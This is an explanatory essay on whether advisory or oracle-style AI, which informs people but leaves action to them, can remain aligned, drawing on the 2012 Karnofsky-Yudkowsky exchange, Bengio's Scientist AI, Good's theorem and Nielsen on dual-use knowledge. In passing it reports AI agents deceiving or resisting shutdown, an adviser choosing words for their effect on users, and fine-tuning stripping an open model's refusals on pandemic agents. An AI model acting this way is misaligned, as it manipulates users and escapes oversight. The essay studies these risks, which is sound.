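# Whether AI that informs people, rather than acting for them, can stay aligned with human aims

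## What it means for an AI to supply understanding

Advisory AI affects the world only through what people do with its answers. A program that works out a route or explains a tax rule is advisory as long as a person does the driving or files the return. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses and takes actions itself to reach a goal over many steps, such as sending emails, moving money or editing code.

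The difference between informing people and acting for them matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the worry in the field is about agents. A capable agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal might deceive people or resist shutdown, because those steps help with almost any goal. Some writers argue that people mostly fail to get what they want because they do not know how. On this view, a machine that supplied the missing knowledge and left the acting to people would bring much of the benefit of advanced AI with little of the danger.

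The knowledge in question is instrumental knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to bring about something one already wants. A farmer who wants a bigger harvest gains it by learning which nutrient the soil lacks. Instrumental knowledge alone is not enough to decide whether to keep farming.

### Oracles, agents and three cases between them

An oracle is an advisory AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the standard treatment of the idea, *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their definition covers how a system affects the world, but leaves open whether it has goals. For example, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe question-answering systems whose only goal is to answer correctly. They consider it a safety benefit that engineers can build these systems without long-term goals.

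Definitions of "agent" vary in breadth. The broadest comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats it. It covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, requires a loop organised around a task, in which the system observes, keeps track of the situation, picks an action, acts, and adjusts to what happened. This excludes a single call to a language model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a matter of degree. It grows with intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do), and goal-directedness, which means favouring some outcomes in the world over others and selecting outputs accordingly.

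The same model can inform people or act for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "scaffolding" for the tools and code that developers wrap around a model to turn it into an agent.

A satnav is a clear example of an adviser. The driver names a destination, the software scores possible routes, and the driver decides whether to follow its directions. Unlike an oracle, it gives new instructions unasked when the driver misses a turn. It also keeps tracking the car and recalculating, so a test that looked only for a loop with a goal might count it as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a sharper test: agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing what to do) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If drivers in one town responded to "turn left" by turning right, an ordinary satnav would go on announcing left turns.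 A satnav that looked identical on the dashboard, but that its makers kept training on how many cars arrive, would learn to announce "right" in that town. It would then be choosing words for their effect on drivers.

A route planner connected to a vehicle's steering would clearly be an agent. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes took the same view in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*. When a reader asked him about a voice assistant that could phone a hospital on request, he said it would definitely be an agent.

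A written diagnosis involves no loop, since the patient sends in symptoms and test results, gets a report back, and the exchange ends. A system that works this way is an oracle in the strict sense. But a diagnosis alone tells the patient what is wrong, and it becomes instrumental knowledge only when combined with some account of what would help.

The form of a system's report also doesn't show how the system chose its contents. In his 2012 *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (a nonprofit working on the risks of advanced AI), retold a reader's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and close, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. The result depends on the patient's own decision, and the forecast comes true. Yudkowsky uses the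 case to argue against scoring a system on the accuracy of what it leads the user to believe. He adds that scoring it on how good the outcome is would not obviously help, since a useful falsehood might then score best.

The hardest case is a chatbot whose plan a user carries out line by line without reading it. The chatbot is still an adviser under the definition, because nothing happens unless the user acts, but the user contributes little beyond carrying out the plan. Something close to this already happens. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found a cluster of users who asked it to write their romantic messages, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and the users seem to have sent the messages nearly unchanged. Some users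 in the wider sample later regretted messages that Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me"). Such cases are rare, with severe forms of the patterns studied appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study also relied on transcripts, so it mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

How to classify this case depends on whether the user reports back. Someone who runs one unread plan has carried out a single action for the system. Someone who returns after each step, describes what happened and asks what to do next has created a feedback loop, which Bengio and colleagues identify as a way to turn a non-agentic system into an agent. In that case, the chatbot probably remains advisory, while the chatbot and user together make up an agent. Byrnes proposed that very capable systems be allowed to do nothing except put pixels on a screen. The unread plan fully satisfies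 his rule, but one of his readers objected that people who remain in the loop only technically may make little difference.

### "Aligned" without goals

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that many in the field now use, in which an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition is about motives, so an assistant who buys you apples because they believe you like them is aligned even if you prefer oranges. On Christiano's account, teaching the assistant more about your tastes would make them better at the job but no more aligned.

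Under this definition, a satnav is neither aligned nor misaligned, because it is not trying to do what the driver wants, or anything else. Yet a driver it directs to the wrong town has a legitimate complaint about it.

An AI system is aligned in its goals if it is trying to do what the people it serves want. It is aligned in its effects if using it furthers people's aims as they themselves see them, whether or not the system has goals. The second sense already appears in the literature, though not under that name. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment as outputs that systematically steer decisions toward outcomes other than the intended ones. Sharma and colleagues judge a conversation by whether it pushes the user toward false beliefs, value judgments that are not really the user's own, or actions that go against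 the user's values. By that standard, a person who loses the ability to navigate by the stars and gains GPS has lost a skill but no power over their life.

Either sense can hold without the other. The apple-buying assistant has the right goal but brings home the wrong fruit, while a good satnav gets people home with no goal of its own. The case for advisory AI is that its effects could further people's aims without anyone first working out how to give a machine the right goals.

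Christiano's aligned assistant would consider asking whether you prefer apples or oranges, but a system that isn't trying to help has no reason to ask unless its designers build the question in. Such a system will also plan a route for a burglar as readily as for an ambulance, and the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues explicitly leaves deliberate misuse outside its safety argument. Wei Dai, another alignment researcher, raised a related objection to Christiano's definition, arguing that it moves some crucial problems out of "alignment" and into mere competence. These include helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Such problems are a large part of what can still go wrong with an adviser that has no goals.

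### The 2012 exchange on tools and agents

The "Holden" in Yudkowsky's title is Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012 he explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an agent.

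Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, and he described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other options that scored well. Because the tool is not instructed to maximise anything in the world, Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe it as wanting something, and he saw no reason to expect deception from it. He distinguished his tool from the oracles he had read about, which seemed to him to be agents either locked in a box or carefully designed to want to be helpful.

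Yudkowsky replied that the tool sounds simple only when described in English. To "summarise for the user", a system far more capable than its users would have to model the user and the universe, predict how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. Such a program searches through possible things to tell a person and selects among them by their effect on that person's mind.

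Explanation also has limits. The full reason a chess computer such as Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check for themselves that the protein folds as promised. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky did not completely deny that tools might be safer, but he argued that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for them.

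Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about the step in which the AI reports its results to the user. With Google Maps that step is trivial, because the map is all the explanation a driver needs, and Karnofsky's separation between scoring options and displaying them holds up well. With a plan that nobody can check, somebody has to decide what a good report is, and Yudkowsky's worry applies once that decision takes the user's reaction into account. Karnofsky could fairly answer that the software of 2012 displayed its results without any such standard for reports. Today's chatbots fit his picture less well, because a language model doesn't score options in one stage and display them in another. Its whole output is the words it chooses, and developers commonly train it on which answers human evaluators prefer.

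In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his co-authors revived the idea by proposing "Scientist AI", a system designed to understand the world rather than pursue goals in it. Their 2026 paper contrasts this design with older work on oracles, which looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it was built. They would instead train the system so that preferences are very unlikely to form.

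### The argument in five premises

The case for advisory AI holds that an AI which supplies understanding and leaves action to people can serve human aims with little risk. No single author sets out the whole case, so this version combines the views of its various defenders. The argument needs five premises, and only the second is about the AI's inner workings.

1. Many human goals go unmet for want of knowledge. The physicist David Deutsch holds the boldest version of this. In an email exchange with the science writer John Horgan, which Horgan published as *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he defined optimism as the proposition that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge", and that the knowledge is attainable. The argument can manage with "many". It does need the missing knowledge to be instrumental, because no amount of information removes a value conflict, meaning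 a clash between aims, within one person or between people, that would remain if everyone agreed on the facts.

2. A system can understand without wanting. Bengio and his co-authors defend this most fully. They distinguish honestly predicting what agents do, and what their actions cause, from being an agent that shapes its predictions to influence events. Yudkowsky had earlier argued the contrary, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes: an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think.

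3. Informing leaves the choice with people. This is Karnofsky's point about the route on the screen, which he can "consider, use and export or discard" as he wishes. The unread plan meets the premise in form while leaving very little choice in practice.

4. People keep the ability to judge and use what they are told. Defenders of advisory AI mostly take this for granted. Karnofsky comes nearest to stating it when he predicts that a tool would give people a transparent view of its reasoning. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect that a person could question their system about each step of an explanation. The protein that nobody can check is the obvious difficulty.

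5. Such a system can stay advisory and still be useful enough. Karnofsky expected a very capable tool to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent, and Bengio and colleagues argue that people could reap many of AI's benefits, in science above all, from a system that does not act. Byrnes added a political reason: outside auditors might be able to verify a ban on everything but answering, whereas any limit on how much an agent may do would be blurry. He has since attached a note to his post, dated 2022, warning that it does not reflect his current thinking. The essayist Gwern gave the standing objection its best-known title, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*: a system that acts can do more, and faster, so people will keep turning advisers into agents.

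## Missing knowledge and conflicting aims as reasons goals go unmet

The case for advisory AI starts from the premise that many human goals go unmet because people lack knowledge. Suppose two residents of a badly run town disagree about why the council hasn't fixed the roads. One thinks the council doesn't know how, and the other thinks it knows how but would rather spend the money on something else. A good adviser could help a great deal if the first resident is right, but very little if the second is.

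### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson distinguished these two situations in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). Two people disagree in belief when one believes something and the other disbelieves it. They disagree in interest when one is for something, the other is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's preference unchanged. Stevenson later replaced "interest" with "attitude", which became the standard term.

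In his example, A wants to spend the evening at the cinema and B at the symphony. A mentions that the film stars Greta Garbo, whom B admires, and B answers that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. Each is using facts to try to change what the other wants. This can work, since B may well want to see the film after learning who is in it. In that case, their disagreement in attitude came from a difference in belief, and information ended it.

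Stevenson then asked whether information could always settle ethical disagreements. In his example, A and B argue about a public dole, and A is sympathetic by nature while B isn't. Even if they discovered every consequence of the dole, A might still call it good and B bad. The same might happen if A were poor and unemployed and B were rich. Stevenson concluded that facts can settle an ethical disagreement only to the extent that it comes from differences in belief, and he saw little reason to think that all ethical disagreements do. He reached a similar conclusion in his 1944 book *Ethics and Language*.

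This distinction allows exact definitions of both reasons goals go unmet. A goal goes unmet for lack of instrumental knowledge when someone wants an outcome, could take an action that would bring it about, and would take that action if they knew it would work. A goal goes unmet because of a value conflict when reaching it would require giving up another aim, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

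The definitions suggest a test. Suppose everyone suddenly shared all true beliefs about how the world works, what each option would lead to and what everyone else wants, while their aims, possessions and characters stayed the same. The problems that would then disappear are failures of knowledge, and the rest have some other cause. The test includes only factual beliefs, because also giving people true beliefs about what they ought to want, if there are any, would assume away the conflicts the test is meant to find.

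The test should include beliefs about what other people want, because some apparent value conflicts are mistakes about the other side's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer entry on Stevenson classifies disagreement about attitudes as a kind of disagreement in belief. For example, a woman who opposes her neighbour's fence because she thinks he wants to shut her out may drop her objection when she learns that he wants to keep his dog in.

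Most real disputes involve both missing knowledge and conflicting aims. Stevenson's example is a union arguing with a company over wages. The union wants a raise and the company opposes it, and no set of accounts will change that by itself. But they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. An adviser could settle those questions, and the two sides would then know how much of their dispute remained.

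### A town short of water

Not everything that survives the test is a value conflict. People may lack the means to do what they know would work. They may have weakness of will, meaning they know what would best serve their aims but don't do it. Or they may fail to coordinate, so that everyone would prefer some joint outcome to the one they have, but nobody can achieve it alone.

Imagine a town that needs 10 million litres of water a day and gets 8 million. Five things stand between it and enough water.

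| What is wrong | Litres a day at stake | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A buried main has cracked and nobody knows where | 0.8 million | Missing instrumental knowledge |
| Households intend to stop watering their lawns, and don't | 0.3 million | Weakness of will |
| Well owners over-pump a shared aquifer, each waiting for the others to stop | 0.5 million | Failure to coordinate |
| Farmers want more of the river for crops, and other residents want it left to flow | 0.4 million | Value conflict |
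| A pipeline to a distant lake costs more than the town can borrow | 2 million | Lack of means |

The town already employs a repair crew, so once the crew knows where the crack is, it can recover 0.8 million litres, or 40% of the shortage. The other four problems would remain.

The wells are the awkward case because the owners' interests conflict slightly. Each would do best if the others cut back and she didn't. It is still a coordination failure, because all of them would prefer a general limit to general over-pumping. Telling them about this shared preference doesn't solve the problem, since each also learns that the others would like to cheat.

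Given more time, knowledge can help with problems further down the table. Someone may find a cheaper way to lay pipe, making the pipeline affordable. The council may learn how other places meter their wells and fine offenders, so that the owners start keeping their agreement. Farmers may learn to grow the same crop with half the water. They would still care less about the river than the other residents do, but the difference would no longer do anyone much harm.

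Scarcity turns harmless differences into conflicts. The encyclopedia's older entry on Stevenson describes two researchers who agree that two treatments may each cure a different disease, but who have money for only one treatment. If they had money for both, they would not need to argue over which to fund.

The share of failures that come from missing knowledge depends partly on how much time people have. It is smaller if a town has a week to meet a goal than if it has thirty years.

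### The case that knowledge is what people lack

David Deutsch argues that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. He bases this on a claim about physics, summarised in Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019), that people with the right knowledge can bring about any physical transformation the laws of physics allow. On this view, if an improvement is physically possible but hasn't happened, the knowledge of how to make it happen must be missing. In the passage on *The Principle of Optimism* in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch describes optimism as a way of explaining failure rather than predicting success. When people try to improve things and fail, he writes, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time".

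The words "in time" let Deutsch count the unaffordable pipeline as a failure of knowledge, because a town that had known more, and known it sooner, could have afforded it.

Readers tend to raise the same objection. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a Fallible Pieces essay sympathetic to Deutsch, imagines someone asking whether insufficient knowledge caused Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Deutsch has two possible answers. One is that the people who might have stopped these men didn't know how to in time. This is fair, but the knowledge would have had to reach the opponents and not the dictators, who were also pursuing aims. The other is that the dictators' aims were themselves errors, since Deutsch thinks people can be wrong about morality and can make progress in it. That may be so, but it stretches "knowledge" well beyond knowing how to achieve one's aims. If having bad aims counts as not knowing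 something, an AI that only told people how to get what they already want would do nothing about some of the worst evils.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a narrower claim that fits the case for advisory AI better. In *Futarchy*, Hanson (2000) pointed out that nations differ vastly in wealth, and that neither natural resources nor human abilities explain most of the gap. He thought much of it came from poor nations more often adopting "dumb policies". Many of these nations are democracies, so voting alone doesn't prevent the problem. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described democracy as two systems in one, the first aggregating people's values and the second their information. He thinks the second works badly, and he would reform only that part.

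*Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) describes a version of Hanson's reform in which voters say what they want, elected representatives oversee a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies will raise it. For each proposal, traders bet on the value of the measure if the proposal passes and on its value if the proposal fails. The government adopts the proposal when market prices clearly imply a higher value with it than without it. Traders who know something can profit by moving the price, so in theory the price reflects what they know.

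This system of government is built on Stevenson's distinction. Suppose a dam would add 3 million a year to farm income and dry up the river for 20 days a year. Traders may predict both numbers very well, but the decision also depends on how much the town's welfare measure values a day of flowing river. The dam comes out 1 million ahead if a day is valued at 100,000, and 1 million behind if it is valued at 200,000. Two towns with the same facts and equally good markets could therefore make opposite decisions. Hanson would accept this, since he deliberately leaves values to the voters, but it turns every conflict of values about the river into a dispute over one number in the welfare measure.

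The psychiatrist Scott Alexander called the attitude behind such proposals "mistake theory" in *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He credited the idea to one of his commenters. Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, with the state as the patient and everyone as a doctor arguing about the diagnosis. Once they all understand the situation, they can agree on a treatment. Mistake theorists value debate and research, and hope to save the world by making experts, politicians and voters smarter. They think of racism as a cognitive bias. Alexander divides them into "easy" mistake theorists, who think stupid people are getting simple questions wrong, and "hard" ones, who think the questions are really difficult. His example of a difficult question is the minimum wage, on which studies conflict.

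Advisory AI appeals most naturally to the hard sort of mistake theorist, since easy mistakes are ones that a library could already have fixed.

### The case that aims clash

Alexander's conflict theorists treat politics as war, in which groups with different interests fight over whom the state will serve. An employee can debate a boss about a raise, but both know they are on opposite sides, and the result depends mostly on their relative power. On this view, white racists correctly see that white supremacy puts them on top, and they want to stay there. Conflict theorists think the powerless lose because they are divided, not because they are ignorant, so they want more passion in politics, while mistake theorists want more intelligence.

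Conflict theorists also distrust advisers. In Alexander's caricature of their view, whenever someone proposes taking a little money from the rich to feed the poor, an expert appears with a glossy presentation on why this would make the Yellowstone supervolcano erupt. Information always comes from someone with interests, and the same concern applies to an AI adviser because it has an owner. One of Alexander's readers correctly replied in the comments that a self-interested expert can still be right, in which case the policy would cause the eruption. Knowing who paid for a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false.

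Alexander thought in 2018 that mistake theory was probably more helpful than conflict theory, though he was less sure than before. He admitted that he had caricatured both sides, and in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) he compared them to left and right, or introvert and extravert, with nearly everyone somewhere in between. The blog Omniorthogonal (2018) was harsher, quoting his earlier remark that nobody has "any real policy disagreements" and arguing that he dreaded conflict so much that he could no longer see it was possible.

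In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, Alexander argues that simple conflict theory has a free-rider problem. One person's efforts hardly affect which side wins, so people who cared only about their own share would mostly stay home and let others fight. He adds that this doesn't make simple mistake theory right.

"Mistake" covers more than ignorance. The Alignment Forum's *Conflict vs Mistake* briefly defines mistake theorists as those who blame society's problems on people being bad at achieving common goals. The over-pumped wells fit that description, even though every well owner there knows all the relevant facts. So a mistake theorist can, without contradiction, doubt that better information would fix much.

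Alexander's post also describes a "hard" conflict theory, in which neither side is a villain. His example is a clash between people who want to end poverty by spreading modern industrial civilisation and people who want to preserve traditional cultures. Both sides want something an outsider can recognise as good.

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued, most famously in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, that some good things are incompatible, so having more of one means having less of another. One of his examples was liberty and equality, since people left entirely free will end up unequal, and keeping them equal requires restraining them. Another was justice and mercy. A judge deciding whether to pardon a guilty man must give up some justice or some mercy, even if she knows every relevant fact and nobody opposes her, because her own aims conflict.

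Berlin thought that much of Western philosophy had denied that genuine values can conflict by assuming three things: that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. An advisory AI needs only the first two to hold, and only for questions about means. Deutsch's claim that all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge seems to need the third as well.

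A defender of the knowledge view can point out that many supposedly tragic choices have turned out to depend on the technology of the day. The needs of the farmers and the river looked irreconcilable until someone worked out how to irrigate with less water. This seems right for conflicts over scarce things, which are very common, but no invention will let the judge both punish a man in full and let him off. Neither Deutsch nor Berlin tried to count how many human disappointments come from each kind of conflict.

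Politics can also keep people from using knowledge they already have. When Deutsch debated the astrophysicist Martin Rees in 2015, Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, according to the summary with organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015). Someone with both views could accept that an AI adviser would be brilliant and still expect it to help little where people's aims conflict.

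### What free information is worth to one person

The premise looks strongest for a single person with settled aims whose choices affect nobody else. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem for that case in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's puzzle about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had proved much the same result in an unpublished note, which was found in his archive in 1986, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related result in 1931.

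Good proved that a rational chooser never lowers their expected payoff by looking at free evidence before deciding. Looking raises the expected payoff whenever some possible result would change the choice.

Take a farmer who must decide whether to plant early or late. The rain will come early with probability 0.6. A well-timed planting pays 100 and a mistimed one pays 40. With no forecast she should plant early, which gives her

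0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76.

Planting late would give her 64. She then gets a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether the rain is early or late. There is a 0.48 chance that the rain is early and the forecast predicts it (0.6 × 0.8), and a 0.08 chance that the rain is late and the forecast wrongly predicts early rain (0.4 × 0.2). If she plants early when the forecast predicts early rain, those two cases add 0.48 × 100 + 0.08 × 40 = 51.2 to her expected payoff. The other cells work the same way.

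| | Forecast: early rain | Forecast: late rain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant early | 51.2 | 24.8 | 76 |
| Plant late | 27.2 | 36.8 | 64 |
| Best choice for each forecast | 51.2 | 36.8 | 88 |

Without the forecast, she has to pick one row and accept its total. With the forecast, she can take the larger number in each column, for a total of 88. A perfect forecast would raise the total to 100.

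The proof of the theorem is this table made general. Write f(j, k) for the number in the row for act j and the column for evidence k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

because adding up the best entry in each column can never give less than the best single row. The two sides are equal only when one row is best in every column. In that case the evidence couldn't have changed her mind, and it was worth nothing. For this farmer, any forecast that is right 60% of the time or less is worthless in that sense. She would plant early whatever it predicted, and she would still expect 76.

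The expected payoffs in Good's result are calculated from the probabilities of the person who receives the information, so they can be wrong if her probabilities are. If she trusts a forecast as 80% reliable when it is right only 55% of the time, she will follow it and average 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 40 = 73, which is worse than if she had never heard it. Hosiasson was aware of this gap between expected and actual payoffs. One of Hosiasson's two arguments assumes that the chooser's probabilities match the actual frequencies, and it shows that actual gains will be at least as large with more evidence. The other drops that assumption and shows only that the chooser will expect to do at least as well.

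The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calling the general conclusion "clearly false". In his simplest case, you prefer a crime novel to a biography because you enjoy suspense. If you read a plot summary before choosing, you will know who the villain is and will have to settle for the biography. The proof assumes that learning something doesn't change what any act is worth, but here the summary makes reading the novel less enjoyable.

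Schwarz's other cases depend on somebody having arranged things around your choice. In one, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick if you had no evidence, and has put a dollar in it. If you choose without evidence, you get the dollar. A friend offers you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff falls to 90 cents. The example is far-fetched, but companies and governments do arrange things around what people are likely to do, and they can keep doing so after people start getting better advice.

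The proof also assumes that you will act sensibly on what you learn. A dieter may be worse off for learning that there is cake in the kitchen, and he may know in advance that he would be.

For most decisions that one person makes about her own affairs, reliable free information still either helps her or makes no difference.

### How a true forecast can hurt two people at once

With two farmers, the guarantee no longer holds, even if both are perfectly rational and the forecast is never wrong. Suppose rain will fall on only one of their farms this year, and each farm is equally likely to get it. The farmer who gets the rain will get 100 and the other will get nothing. Neither can do anything about the weather, but they can sign a contract today to split whatever comes, and then each is sure of 50.

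We can measure what the contract is worth by assuming that each farmer's utility is the square root of income, a common way to express that the first 50 matters more to someone than the second 50. With the contract, each has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. Without it, each has an even chance of √100 or √0, which averages 5. A certain income of only 25 would give the same utility.

Now, before the farmers sign, a free and perfectly accurate public forecast reveals whose farm will get the rain. The lucky farmer no longer has a reason to sign, and the unlucky one has nothing to offer her. Before the forecast comes out, each farmer therefore faces the old gamble again, and her expected utility falls from 7.07 to 5 even though the forecast is accurate.

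Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He asked how much a community should collectively pay an outsider who could tell all its members at once which future was coming, and answered "NONE".

Good's theorem still holds, because it applies to choices from a fixed set of options, and the public forecast removes the contract from that set. Each farmer would still want the forecast for herself. If she alone could see it, she would sign when the news was bad and refuse when it was good. Provided that her neighbour suspected nothing, her expected utility would rise to 8.54 and her neighbour's would drop to 3.54. So both have a reason to seek the information, but if both find it, they are worse off than if neither had looked.

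A real forecast usually lets people do something useful as well. Suppose a farmer who knows her crop will fail can take a job in town instead. If the job pays about 17, the gain from the warning just makes up for the lost insurance. If it pays 30, the forecast is worth having, since each farmer's expected utility is 7.74. They could do better still by signing the insurance contract before reading the forecast. If the contract covers wages too, they share 130 and each has a utility of 8.06. People who know a forecast is coming can therefore avoid the damage by insuring themselves first.

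*The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) models the same trade-off for a whole economy, in which people own capital of uncertain quality and can't write insurance contracts. If nobody knows whose capital is good, everybody sells at an average price and buyers hold a little of everything, so the risk cancels out. If the quality is public, trade stops, but each person can adjust how much they work to suit the capital they have. Public information makes people worse off when they gain little from adjusting their work compared with what they gain from trading, but they would use it anyway if they had it. The paper mentions the geography of a disease as a practical case. Residents of an unhealthy area who learn of the danger can protect themselves, but the price of their houses may fall.

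Other arrangements besides insurance also rely on people not knowing things. *Relational Communication* (2019) is a theoretical study of long-running relationships in which people keep their promises because they would be worse off later if they didn't. More public information can make such promises harder to sustain. As a rough example, a well owner who doesn't know which years will be dry may find a pumping limit worth keeping on average. If she knows the limit will hurt her most this year, she has a much stronger reason to break it.

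An AI that answered everybody truthfully and at little cost would come close to a public forecast on many subjects at once. The models show that this could do harm, but not how often it would. The harm arises when people share a risk, haven't yet made arrangements for it, and can't do much with the warning. Unregulated health insurance fits these conditions quite well, but most questions people ask an adviser, such as those about boilers or tax forms, don't fit them at all.

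### Knowledge that serves harmful aims

Both farmers wanted something harmless, but Good's theorem also applies to a poisoner choosing between two poisons, who expects to do at least as well with more information. Instrumental knowledge helps people get what they want, including people who want terrible things.

The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen builds an argument about AI on this point in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. He thinks the underlying danger is the power that deep understanding gives to any person or machine that wields it, and that most of the debate wrongly focuses on whether such a system would escape human control.

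Nielsen argues that deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics helped bring about semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons, and people couldn't have had those benefits without the weapons. A machine built to find helpful truths will also find dangerous ones. Nielsen asks whether there might be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but if one exists, a machine that speeds up science may find it centuries earlier than people would have, or find one that people would never have found.

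Only a few people would need to want mass death for better advice to be dangerous. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders were trying to bring about the end of the world. They made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed dozens of people with it. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. The cult had the will and some of the knowledge, and better advice might have supplied the knowledge it lacked.

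Much of this applies to an advisory AI as well as to an agent. Leaving the action to people guards against an AI with bad aims of its own, but not against a user with bad aims. An adviser's effects could match the aims of the person asking and still be disastrous for everyone else. Nielsen's scenarios, however, assume a system that can also act in the world. Researchers can measure in trials how much practical help an adviser gives a novice with a dangerous project. Nielsen acknowledges that the whole discussion is still at the stage of toy models. He thinks a recipe for ruin probably exists, while an acquaintance whose judgment he respects thinks it extremely unlikely.

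One reply is that the adviser can refuse dangerous requests. Developers already train their models to do this, and Nielsen grants that it has had some success, but he doubts that it will last. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal, while people constantly dispute the boundary between safe and dangerous truths, and armies, open-source developers and idealists will all draw it in different places. In 2023, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful on pandemic agents. Refusing also complicates the case for advisory AI, because somebody has to decide which aims the adviser will serve. The idea was attractive because nobody would need to build that judgment into a machine. Keeping it out of the model would still leave the people who run the service to make it.

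Nielsen thinks the best sceptical response is to point to safeguards outside the AI. Governments can control the equipment for making biological agents, require firms to screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and use the police and intelligence services. People have mostly handled new technologies this way, allowing them first and dealing with problems as they appeared. He expects this to keep working in the short term, but over a longer period he worries about sudden jumps, which even informed people may not foresee. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. There is also no guarantee that defence will be as easy as attack.

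The other half of the reply is to favour defensive knowledge, so that vaccines and detection get ahead of the weapons. Nielsen supports this idea, known as differential technological development or d/acc, among other names, but he worries that building AI models pays better and brings more prestige than building protections. The line between defensive and dangerous knowledge is also sometimes blurred. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear test that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Better physics beforehand would have let the designers clear a wider area, but it would also have shown them that they had a much more powerful bomb.

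People sometimes withhold dangerous knowledge. Scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might evade immune defences, recently published a warning and publicly gave up the work. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design so simple that he was unwilling to describe it. He kept the method to himself, but after McPhee's book came out, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Scarcity offers less protection against engineered viruses, because their ingredients are much easier to get than plutonium.

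## What happens when people are given the knowledge they lacked

Researchers can test whether ignorance led to a poor harvest or to a boy leaving school early, which can't be seen from the outcome alone. They choose some people at random, tell them something true that bears on a decision, and compare what they do next with what the others do. If missing knowledge was the obstacle, their decisions should change and their results should improve. The new fact should make little difference if the obstacle was poverty, weakness of will or a value conflict.

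### Farmers and schoolboys who lacked a fact

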